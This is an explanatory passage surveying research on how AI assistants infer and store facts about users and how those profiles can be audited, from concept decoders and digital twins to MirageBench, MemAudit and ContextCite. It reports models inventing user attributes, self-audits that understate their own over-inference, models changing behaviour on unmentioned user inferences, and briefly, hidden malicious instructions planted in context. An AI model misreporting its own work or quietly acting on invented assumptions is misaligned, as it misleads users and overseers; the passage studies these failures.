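A decoder answers in plain words but doesn't show how it reached the answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, also from Transluce, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a list of concepts between the activations and the decoder so that people can inspect what the decoder used.

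The first part of the system, the encoder, has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the activations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the user's message, it passes only the 16 strongest concepts to the decoder. The decoder answers questions from these lists, without access to the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

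The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder summarised the activations from one stretch of a passage, and the decoder had to predict the words that followed. They then trained the decoder on SynthSys, holding back gender and age. A separate automated process described each concept based on the passages that activated it most.

On gender and age, the system did about as well as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations, provided that the first stage used at least 36 million tokens of text. This suggests that the short lists lost little of the information needed to infer these two attributes. The system did poorly with a dictionary from a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained with the decoder. The test used synthetic prompts, not real conversations.

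The concepts are readable but would not always help a user. In one example, a user identified as a woman in the system prompt asked about brain fog. The relevant concepts included one for the word "gender" and another for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another example, a man asked about hormonal imbalances, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A researcher can see why male names might be active, but a user who found "Jeff" in a profile would probably think the system had confused him with someone else.

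Researchers can also use the list to check the decoder's claims. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder why a model had refused 50 harmful requests, it mentioned legal liability about half the time, although the model itself usually cited safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, a concept described partly in terms of legal contexts was among the most active. This is only weak support for the decoder's answer, because requests about crimes might activate a legal concept whatever the reason for refusing. For a user model, the check may be most useful when the list doesn't support the decoder's claim. If the decoder calls someone a retired teacher but nothing on the list relates to age, work or schools, there is little reason to believe the claim.

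### Whether the model uses what the tools find

Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. For example, a probe might correctly read a user's age from the activations even though the model writes the same recipe it would write for anyone.

Steering is the usual reply to this objection, since changing an unused number shouldn't change the output. But a large enough edit in any direction can disturb a model, so a steering result is hard to interpret without a comparison to random edits. In tests by Holmov and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, random edits changed 27% of the answers. Their learned edits had about twice the effect, a real difference but much smaller than on Llama.

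Researchers can also trace which of a model's neurons contribute to an output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies this to user models. In one test, a user says they like the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model must fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style summary box about that user.

Choi and colleagues used the same tracing method to find neurons linked to particular countries: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened the French neurons, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and so did the decoder. The one-layer and all-layer decoders both tracked such edits well, although neither had been trained on them. This is good evidence that the decoder reads information the model uses.

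In that test, though, the model had to write down the attribute itself. An assumption that affects the country field of a summary box may have no effect on a dinner recipe. Sood reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that decoders that describe activations in free text are a poor guide to whether such an effect occurred. Sood gave the models survey questions with a suggested answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. A simple classifier could tell from the description which answer the model gave, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It could barely tell whether the suggestion had changed that answer, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.60, where chance is 0.5.

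A counterfactual test can show whether an assumption affected a particular answer. The host could ask for a weeknight meal twice, once normally and once with any "vegan" direction suppressed. If both answers suggested lentils, that assumption probably wasn't the reason.

### Whether the decoder is guessing

A decoder is itself a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer from its own knowledge. Suppose a user writes about having kimchi stew every morning. A decoder that recovered the word "kimchi" from the activations could report that the user is Korean even if the model it was reading had not inferred this.

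Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this is a serious problem. They tested decoders on factual questions from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency. On Llama, a LatentQA-type decoder averaged 64%, the same as a model given the original text and no activations. On Ministral, the text-only model did better, by 68% to 61%.

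They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. On most questions, answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as using the decoder. When they set up a decoder to have information that the model it was reading lacked, the decoder often answered from that information.

The Transluce tests are harder to pass by guessing. They score the decoder against the model's behaviour rather than the facts, and on PRISM the decoder agreed with the behaviour more often than with the facts. The neuron edits are even stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state while keeping the user's text the same. A decoder working from the text alone would have given the same answer every time.

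This reply doesn't fully explain the 73%. The decoder began as a copy of the model whose activations it reads, so the two might make the same guess from the same words. Asking the model directly is a partial check, because the model also has the whole text, and it did worse than the decoder on PRISM. But a model may avoid guessing a user's gender when asked outright, which would lower its score even if it could infer the gender from the text. A better check would be to train a second decoder in the same way on text instead of activations. If it also reached 73%, the original result would be little evidence that the activations add anything to the text.

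### Whether the results hold for larger models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't read the activations of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't run the same tests on the chatbots that most people use.

The Transluce team trained a decoder for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Overall, it read that model's beliefs better than the smaller decoder read the smaller model's, but the two decoders were tested on different examples. On real conversations, it matched users' self-reported gender only 47% of the time. Asking the larger model directly matched 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. If so, tools that read activations will matter more for larger models, even though they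 are harder to test there.

Researchers can still study a closed model's behaviour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a memory note about the user's sport and asked it to choose between two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. When the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 chose the male-stereotyped job about 83% of the time. The rate was at least 20 percentage points lower for sports associated with women. When users instead asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose in more than 98% of cases.

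Holmov and colleagues also cite a 2026 Transluce study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that leading models change their behaviour based on inferences about who the user is, and that their responses rarely mention this. Together these results make it likely that large commercial models hold consequential assumptions about their users. The results don't show whether a probe or decoder could read those assumptions accurately, but the companies could test this because they have the activations.

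### Latent Mirror, a proposal

No chatbot currently offers its users a tool that combines these methods. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe a speculative design for one, called Latent Mirror, which they have not built.

In one example of how Latent Mirror would work, a user notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walking routes, and asks why. Latent Mirror would search the user's past conversations and look for features inside the model linked to these suggestions. It might then propose that the model had inferred a chronic health condition, and show the excerpt behind the inference, in which the user had once mentioned a symptom in passing. The user could suppress the feature and compare the new suggestions with the old ones.

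This would let people see, trace and correct a kind of user model that has no profile page. Versions of several steps already work in the laboratory, but mostly on short or synthetic conversations. Nobody has shown that they work on months of one person's history. A model also computes its activations afresh in each conversation, so the system would have to store the user's correction and apply it every time.

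The designers warn that decoders may make up descriptions and that steering can affect unrelated behaviour. In the health example, a made-up description could alarm someone about an illness that they had not been thinking about and the model had not represented.

Even an accurate version would create a privacy risk. Before the user asks, the suspected illness may be recorded only as a pattern of unlabelled numbers. Latent Mirror would turn that pattern into a readable sentence about the user's health. Its designers also note that companies could use the same access to target advertising.

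## Checking a profile claim by claim instead of by one score

Companies that report on the quality of their user models usually give an average over many people. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, using three kinds of test. Recall tests use questions that ChatGPT can answer well only if it remembers a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns. Preference tests check, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Freshness tests use questions whose right answer changes over time, such as a request for takeaway from someone whose trip to Singapore has ended.

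According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new system passed 82.8% of the recall tests, up from 67.9% for the 2025 system and 41.5% for the 2024 one. The preference score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the freshness score from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

Figures like these are good for comparing versions of a system. But like the average accuracy of Meta's interest profiles, they don't show whose profiles contain the mistakes or how much harm each one does.

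The tests also reward ChatGPT for using the right information, and OpenAI describes no penalty for adding wrong information. In OpenAI's own example, a user's past trips show that they enjoy wildlife photography, want strong air conditioning and prefer a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. ChatGPT's sample itinerary for Singapore takes account of all three, but it also tells the user that they "dislike cramped solo seating" and that their need for air conditioning is "unusually strict". The user may have said both things in chats that the post doesn't reproduce. Even if they hadn't, the itinerary would pass a test that only checks whether it fits the known preferences.

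### Simulations of real people

An average is easier to examine when researchers can compare every prediction with the person's own answer. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to answer 177 questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour. GPT-4o picked the person's own answer 68.85% of the time.

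People don't always agree with themselves, though. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore report *normalised accuracy*, which divides the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

A score of 1 means that the simulation predicts someone's answers as well as that person repeats them.

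Two people can have the same normalised accuracy and very different errors. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions, and each give the same answer to eight of them two weeks later. Each person's simulation matches six of the ten original answers, so both have a normalised accuracy of 6/8 = 0.75. Ana's simulation is wrong about four questions on public spending, including the two on which she changed her mind. Ben's is wrong about his religion, politics, marital status and view of abortion, even though he answered those questions the same way both times, so a chatbot that relied on it would treat him as a very different person.

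A score of 0.85 also sounds closer to perfect than it is, because many survey questions have one popular answer. In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and calculated how well a method would do if it gave every participant the most common answer in the sample. The first column below shows their results on 132 of the questions, and the other two are calculated from it.

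| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Divided by the person's consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 57.2% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 58.6% | 0.74 | 6% |
| The interview | 68.2% | 0.87 | 51% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 0.91 | 68% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks later | 78.8% | 1.00 | 100% |

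A method that uses no information about the individual scores 0.73. The last column shows scores after the correction that Garg proposed for probes, with the most common answer as the floor and the person's own consistency as the ceiling. The interview closes about half of the gap between floor and ceiling, which is still substantial, while demographic details alone close hardly any of it.

Park and colleagues also tested directly whether a simulation resembles the person it is based on. They compared its answers with that person's and with those of a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations given only demographic details agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

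The improvement did not carry over to behaviour. Participants also played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. A simulation can therefore predict someone's opinions fairly well but be no better than the group average at predicting how they will divide money.

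### When more detail barely moves the score

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results when they tested "digital twins" on new questions. These twins are simulations given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that their normalised accuracy in the first test was 0.88. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

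They scored each prediction as 1 minus its distance from the real answer, divided by the length of the scale:

| What the simulation knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Random answers score 0.629 because a random point on a scale is rarely at the opposite end from the right one. Hundreds of answers about a person barely improved accuracy beyond what demographic details gave, but they did improve the correlation, which measures how well the simulations capture differences between people.

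Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics. Asked to rate how much they feel a lack of control from 1 to 7, one answers 2 and the other 4. A model with only demographic details might predict 3 for both, while a model with full details might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, so each scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. But only the second model correctly predicts which person feels less in control, though it overstates the lack of control for both.

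A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), found a similar split between groups and individuals. It used people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. With no information about the respondent, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers on the survey's regular questionnaires. Adding a written profile and the most relevant earlier answers raised this to 53.1%. The same information cut the distance between the overall distributions of simulated and real answers by about 42%. That improvement might be useful for market research, but it would do little for any one of the people simulated.

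Jia and colleagues also found that the simulations did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers, whom an average describes least well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a compatible result for personality tests. In many of its experiments, models had a low average error because they stayed close to how people usually score.

### Comparing each claim with the evidence

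The alternative is to check the parts. A checker splits a profile or response into single claims about the person, compares each one with what the person said, and labels it *grounded*, *reasonable*, *stereotype* or *fabricated*, the four classes that Sun and colleagues use. These are their own examples:

| What the person had said | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| They went rock climbing and loved it | The user enjoys rock climbing | Grounded |
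| They were still watching anime at 4 a.m. | The user might be a night owl | Reasonable |
| They are a software engineer | The user's apartment has a modern, functional design | Stereotype |
| They went rock climbing and have a cat | The user wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | Fabricated |

The claim "the user is vegan", drawn from the host's message about Saturday's dinner, should count as fabricated, because the only vegan in the message is the friend. The label marks the entry as bad, but tracing how it got into the profile takes further work.

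The share of unsupported claims depends on how a checker splits the text into claims. Suppose a response says that a climber enjoys climbing and has a modern apartment with warm lighting and a few plants, and only the enjoyment of climbing is supported. If the apartment counts as one claim, half of the claims are unsupported. If its style, lighting and plants count separately, three-quarters are. Two checkers can therefore agree on which details are unsupported and still report different rates, so a list of the labelled claims is more informative than the percentage.

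### The MirageBench results

Sun and colleagues built the MirageBench benchmark to apply these labels at scale. It appeared in August 2026 and uses 150 invented personas. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model being tested receives only three facts, usually the persona's job and one or two hobbies.

The model then performs six tasks for each persona. Twelve models from seven families produced 143,616 claims, and every model over-inferred, at rates from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 26% of a model's claims restated what the persona had said, 31% were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes, so fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping.

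The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
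| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can use the fact that someone climbs to suggest a sensible gift, such as a chalk bag, but it has no facts about the climber's home. A letter of recommendation poses a different problem because it should describe achievements, and the model has facts only about the person's job, hobbies and perhaps a pet.

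The judge, another language model called Claude Opus 4.7, extracted and labelled the claims. Sun and colleagues kept it out of the comparison and told it to base the labels only on the three facts. To check its work, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The two chose the same label 89.8% of the time and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference at all 95.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.863 for the four labels and 0.900 for the over-inference question.

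That is strong agreement, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But only one person checked the labels, so it isn't clear how often two people would have agreed. That person also received claims the judge had already extracted, so the check supports the judge's labels more than the way the judge divided up the text.

**Stereotypical and counter-stereotypical personas.** Sun and colleagues made a third of the personas stereotypical, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and a third counter-stereotypical, such as Derek, a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The rest were neutral. Models over-inferred 44.8% of their claims about stereotypical personas, 43.9% about neutral ones and 37.0% about counter-stereotypical ones. All twelve models had a higher rate for stereotypical personas than for counter-stereotypical ones, by 4.0 to 10.5 percentage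 points.

Stereotype claims accounted for about two-thirds of the overall 7.8-point gap. A likely explanation is that a fact such as the 500-pound deadlift stops a model from assuming that Derek is a typical kindergarten teacher. But the groups' facts also differed, and unusual facts may simply give a model more information.

When a model applies a stereotype to Derek, it is more likely to be wrong, because the researchers designed him to defy stereotypes. The over-inference rate counts a wrong stereotype about him the same as one that happens to fit the nurse, so his lower rate doesn't mean that models serve people like him better.

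### Asking a model to check itself

An outside judge adds cost, so a developer might prefer to have the model check its own claims before storing them. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing each model its finished response and the three facts, then asking it to label every claim it had made.

| Model | Over-inference by its own count | Over-inference by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
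| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all twelve models, those with less over-inference by their own labels tended to have more by the judge's. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label. Qwen3-8B labels nearly everything reasonable, so its low figure reflects lenient labeling.

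With only twelve models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The estimate also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the same calculation on the published figures gives about −0.33. The safer conclusion is that self-reported rates are useless for choosing between models, whether or not the correlation is really negative. If a company advertised that its assistant guesses only 13% of the time, by the assistant's own count, that figure would not help customers judge whether it guesses less than other assistants.

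Self-audit worked better when comparing responses from a single model. Sun and colleagues took the responses in which the judge found more over-inference than usual for that model, and measured how often the self-audit rated them higher than the others. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where chance is 0.5, and eight of the twelve scored 0.75 or above.

This measures whole responses, however, and pools all six tasks. A model could do fairly well by rating its apartment descriptions lower than its gift ideas, without identifying which details it had invented. The researchers also couldn't match individual claims, because the self-audit and the judge divided the text differently. GPT-5.5 found an average of 34 claims in each of its responses, and the judge found 12. A developer could reasonably use self-audit to decide which responses need a closer look, but there is less evidence that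 it can identify the bad entries in a profile.

### What the rates say about stored profiles

MirageBench's 35% to 49% range doesn't measure the share of entries on a memory page that are wrong. The researchers asked models to describe homes they knew nothing about and told them to "be specific and personalized". A user who asks a chatbot to guess what their apartment looks like is playing a game, and may enjoy the invented details. The judge also counted claims that the request implied as over-inference. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, for example, the claim that they are planning a weekend trip counts because it isn't among the three facts.

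Real memory entries look much better on the available evidence. Dash and colleagues measured shared words and classed 84% of the entries they studied as grounded. Invented claims become a problem for a user model if the system saves them and later treats them as facts.

In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, each model kept a written memory of two personas over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had each stored more than 120 inferred attributes per persona, and they removed less than 2% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Some of the growth came from the models' instructions, which were to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. With only two personas, the pilot shows that this build-up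 can happen, but not how common it is.

### Unsupported, false and uncertain

An unsupported claim can be true, and a supported one can be false. For the host, the possibilities look like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the messages** | "Cooked for a vegan friend", which the host said | "Is vegan", which a guest typed on the host's phone |
| **Unsupported** | "Lives with a partner", a lucky guess from the number of recipes | "Is vegan", taken from the friend's diet |

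A judge that can read the messages can choose the row, but usually only the host can choose the column. This is a good reason to show the host each claim with its evidence.

MirageBench checks whether a claim is true separately from whether the evidence supports it. For the truth check, the judge sees each persona's full profile and marks claims as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to verify. But Sun and colleagues mix the two measures in one comparison. When they asked models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect, which they contrast with the much higher over-inference rates in the six tasks. Because the first figure counts false claims and the second counts unsupported ones, the comparison can't show how much less models over-infer when asked directly.

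A label also leaves out how sure the system is. If each claim came with a probability, the system could act on a claim at 95% and ask the user about one at 60%. The probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the claims marked 60% are true.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares ways of getting such probabilities from language models that predict people's survey answers. It scores them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what the person actually answered, so lower is better. Suppose the host, who eats meat, faces a question with three options:

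| Prediction | Meat | Vegetarian | Vegan | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure and right | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| No idea | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Certain and wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Asking the model to write down a probability for every option gave the best results. The probabilities that models compute internally when choosing their next word were often poorly calibrated. A profile page could likewise store the model's stated probability for each diet instead of "vegan" alone.

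Calibration still can't replace comparing each claim with the evidence. If 5% of users are vegan, a system that gives every user a 5% chance of being vegan is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any of them. A stereotype can also be calibrated, if the system's confidence in it matches the group's statistics. And because calibration is an average over many claims, it can't show whether a particular entry in one person's profile is right, which is also true of the other summary metrics.

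Sun and colleagues recommend marking each stored item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating items with no link as guesses. Adding a probability to the mark would distinguish cases that look the same when only one of the two is shown. The assistant should ask about "Vegan, 80%, no supporting statement" before suggesting dinner. It might also ask about "Eats meat, 80%, stated on a form two years ago", but it would be clear that the doubt was about the date.

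## Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Information about a person passes through four steps before it affects a response, and it can go wrong at any of them. Take the user with a nut allergy who gets a recipe with nuts in it:

| Step | What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The user never mentioned the allergy | Search the conversations |
| Stored | The system saved nothing, or saved "dislikes nuts" | Read the whole store |
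| Retrieved | The allergy is in the store, but the system didn't fetch it for this request | Read what the system fetched |
| Used | The model received the allergy and suggested nuts anyway | Give the model the fact directly and ask again |

A fault in storing information is a *write failure*, and a fault in fetching it is a *read failure*. Mentioning the allergy again may fix a write failure but may not help with a read failure, because the system could fail to fetch the new note too.

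### Storage and retrieval in MemAudit

*MemAudit* tests the first three steps on 50 simulated users, each played by a language model. Every user has a hidden list of 31 attributes: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past events, five character traits and five preferences about how an assistant should help. The researchers have the lists, so they can score what a memory system retains against them.

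Each user brings the assistant 31 everyday tasks, one for each attribute. Each task lets the user reveal the attribute without naming it. For example, one user asks whether to pay off a loan early, but says to stop if that would cut into three to six months of expenses, which reveals a cautious attitude to money. A separate model that sees only the task rejects or rewrites it if it gives the attribute away.

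The researchers ran these tasks with five memory settings. One had no memory and one stored every turn word for word. The other three were A-Mem, which writes linked notes and revises them; Mem0, which extracts short facts; and Mem-T, which uses a model trained to manage memory. Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct each attribute from the memory, and another graded the result from 0 to 1. The researchers did this once with the whole store and once with only the five items that the system's search returned.

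| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from whole store | Recovery from top five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Every turn, word for word | 99.9% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.9% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

(Mem-T's store was too long for the model that had to read it, so its 0.130 shows little about what it kept.)

An assistant with no memory completed as many tasks as the others, so we can't tell from task success whether a system has remembered anything about its user. Recovery was about 0.6 at best, and lower with the search an assistant would normally rely on.

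When a reconstruction scored below 0.75, the researchers looked for the cause in stages. They first checked whether the attribute could have come up in the task. If it could, a judge read the conversation to see whether the user had revealed enough to reconstruct it. If the user had, the case counted as a memory failure. If not, the judge decided whether the assistant had never approached the subject or the user had said too little about it. Each row below accounts for all 1,550 attributes.

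| Memory and access | Recovered | Memory failure | Task didn't invite it | Assistant didn't approach it | User said too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word, whole store | 982 | 481 | 43 | 41 | 3 |
| Word for word, top five | 682 | 666 | 56 | 107 | 39 |
| A-Mem, whole store | 950 | 500 | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| A-Mem, top five | 769 | 578 | 49 | 114 | 40 |
| Mem0, whole store | 961 | 494 | 44 | 46 | 5 |
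| Mem0, top five | 628 | 687 | 55 | 132 | 48 |
| Mem-T, top five | 624 | 706 | 60 | 118 | 42 |

Most failures came after the user had revealed the attribute. The difference between the two rows for each system shows its read failures. When access was limited to five items, A-Mem lost 181 attributes, the word-for-word store lost 300 and Mem0 lost 333.

The memory failures in the whole-store rows are harder to interpret. A store that keeps every word can't lose evidence, yet it had 481 memory failures, almost as many as the two systems that rewrite what users say. Most of these failures therefore probably didn't come from losing evidence when writing to the store. The model reading the store may have missed the conclusion, or the judge may have overestimated what the user had revealed. When people checked 30 memory failures, they confirmed in only 22 that the user had disclosed the attribute.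 The 0.6 looks more like the limit of what this model could infer from the conversations than evidence that memory systems discard 40% of what users say.

The labels also depend on how the researchers read the store. In A-Mem's two rows, the number of cases in which the assistant didn't approach the subject rises from 51 with the whole store to 114 with a search, although the conversations are the same. Some attributes can be pieced together from hints in other conversations. With the whole store, these attributes count as recovered and nobody looks for a cause, but when the search misses the hints, they fail and get a label.

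Past events were the hardest to recover. Even with the whole store, A-Mem scored 0.42 on events, compared with 0.77 on preferences about help. An event on the hidden list includes its consequence, which a system can lose while keeping the event itself. The host's entry has a similar fault, since the system kept "vegan" but lost its connection to the friend.

### Whether the assistant uses what it retrieves

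MemAudit covers the fourth step only indirectly, by checking whether the retrieved memories help a model answer in character. They help, but the choice of memory system makes little difference. The systems average 3.72 to 3.77 out of 5 on the relevant measures, compared with 3.39 without memory.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) measures use separately by asking the same questions under three conditions. In P1 the assistant works normally. In P2 it keeps its own store but gets perfect retrieval. In P3 it receives the relevant parts of the original conversation directly. The differences in accuracy then divide the errors:

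read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

error in use = 1 − P3

Suppose the accuracies were 60%, 75% and 90%. Reading and writing would each account for 15 points of error and use would account for 10, which add up to the 40% of questions that the assistant normally gets wrong. *AMemGym* (2026) divides errors into the same three types and reports that writing and reading failures increase as interactions get longer. Use failures fall slightly because more of the errors have already happened at an earlier step.

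These subtractions need many questions with known answers. A developer can use them to find which part of a system to improve, but not to explain a single result, such as why one host got lentils.

### Following the record

The most direct way to trace a single error is to keep a record as the information moves. The evidence lists in student models already record the step from an answer to a skill estimate. An assistant's memory needs a longer record, because one process writes an entry, another may merge it with others, and a third retrieves it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each entry's source, when the system wrote and retrieved it, its later changes, what it affected, and anything that conflicts with it or invalidates it. The survey calls this kind of provenance underdeveloped in current memory systems.

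For the host's entry, "User is vegan", the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Chat of 14 March: "A vegan friend is coming to dinner on Saturday. Can you give me three recipes?" |
| Written | 14 March, by the process that saves memories |
| Changed | Never |
| Retrieved for | "Suggest a quick weeknight meal", 18 March |
| Entries based on it | "Prefers plant-based protein" |

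An engineer could trace the lentils back to the entry, and the entry back to the message. The message doesn't support the entry, so the error happened in the writing step. Working forwards from there leads to a second false entry, about protein, that the host may not have noticed.

The method fails if the system has discarded the links between entries and their sources. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss, which happens when summarising or merging hides where a statement came from, when the person made it, or whether they later corrected it. Even a complete record shows only where an entry came from, not whether it is true or still applies. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which remains traceable after someone has cancelled the booking.

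A retrieval log also doesn't show which items affected the output. If the system fetched five items before suggesting lentils, the log lists all five. Perhaps only one made a difference, and finding out which one takes an experiment.

### Removing one item at a time

A language model bases its answer on its *context*, all the text it receives with a request, including retrieved notes and old chats. A removal test is a counterfactual test on part of that text. *ConMem* (2026) tests single memories this way by generating two answers to a question, one with the memory and one without. A blind comparison, in which the answers are not identified, rates their quality. Because two answers can differ by chance, a separate judgment decides whether the answer generated with the memory used it. The memory then counts as helpful, neutral or harmful for that question.

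Suppose the host's assistant has two relevant items in its context: the saved note "User is vegan" and the old chat about Saturday's dinner. Engineers ask it for a weeknight menu many times under each condition. The figures in this example are invented.

| Saved note | Old chat | Runs with a vegan menu |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% |
| Removed | Present | 85% |
| Present | Removed | 88% |
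| Removed | Removed | **5%** |

Removing the note lowers the rate by five points, removing the chat lowers it by two, and removing both lowers it by 85. With 100 runs per condition, the first two drops could easily be chance, so an engineer who tested one item at a time would conclude that neither mattered and might blame the model's training instead.

Removing the note or the chat alone does not reveal the cause, because the remaining item is enough to produce vegan menus.

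Adding items to an empty context gives the opposite result. The note alone raises the rate from 5% to 88%, and the chat alone to 85%. ConMem leaves the rest of the history out of both answers, so it would probably catch the harmful note, but it wouldn't show that deleting the note leaves the problem almost unchanged.

The table also shows a second error. The false note came from a write failure, but the assistant suggests vegan menus 85% of the time even when it has only the chat. So it also misuses a true message, either by misreading who is vegan or by applying one dinner's menu to every other meal.

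### ContextCite

Two items have only four combinations, but 20 items have more than a million. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of each item from a small random sample of combinations:

1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences. For each part i, let vᵢ be 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Choose 32 combinations at random, keeping each part with a probability of one half.
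3. For each combination, compute p, the probability that the model would produce the original response.
4. Find the weights that best fit these results in the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side converts a probability, which is between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. Each weight w is the score of one part. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

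ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, including removing one sentence at a time. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 85% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the model and the type of attack. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response.

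ContextCite looks for the text that *caused* a statement, even if that text doesn't support it. In the host's case, a tool that searched for supporting text would find none for "the user is vegan", but ContextCite could point to the message that the model misread.

On the invented figures, with the share of vegan menus as p and no LASSO penalty, the best fit gives the note a weight of 2.70 and the chat 2.44, with b at −1.83. Both weights are large, so the method finds the two causes that single removals missed. But its predictions are poor:

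| Context | Invented rate | Rate the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both items | 90% | 96% |
| Chat only | 85% | 65% |
| Note only | 88% | 71% |
| Neither | 5% | 14% |

The formula adds up the separate effects of items and has no term for two items that can substitute for each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some combinations to test the formula on before trusting the scores.

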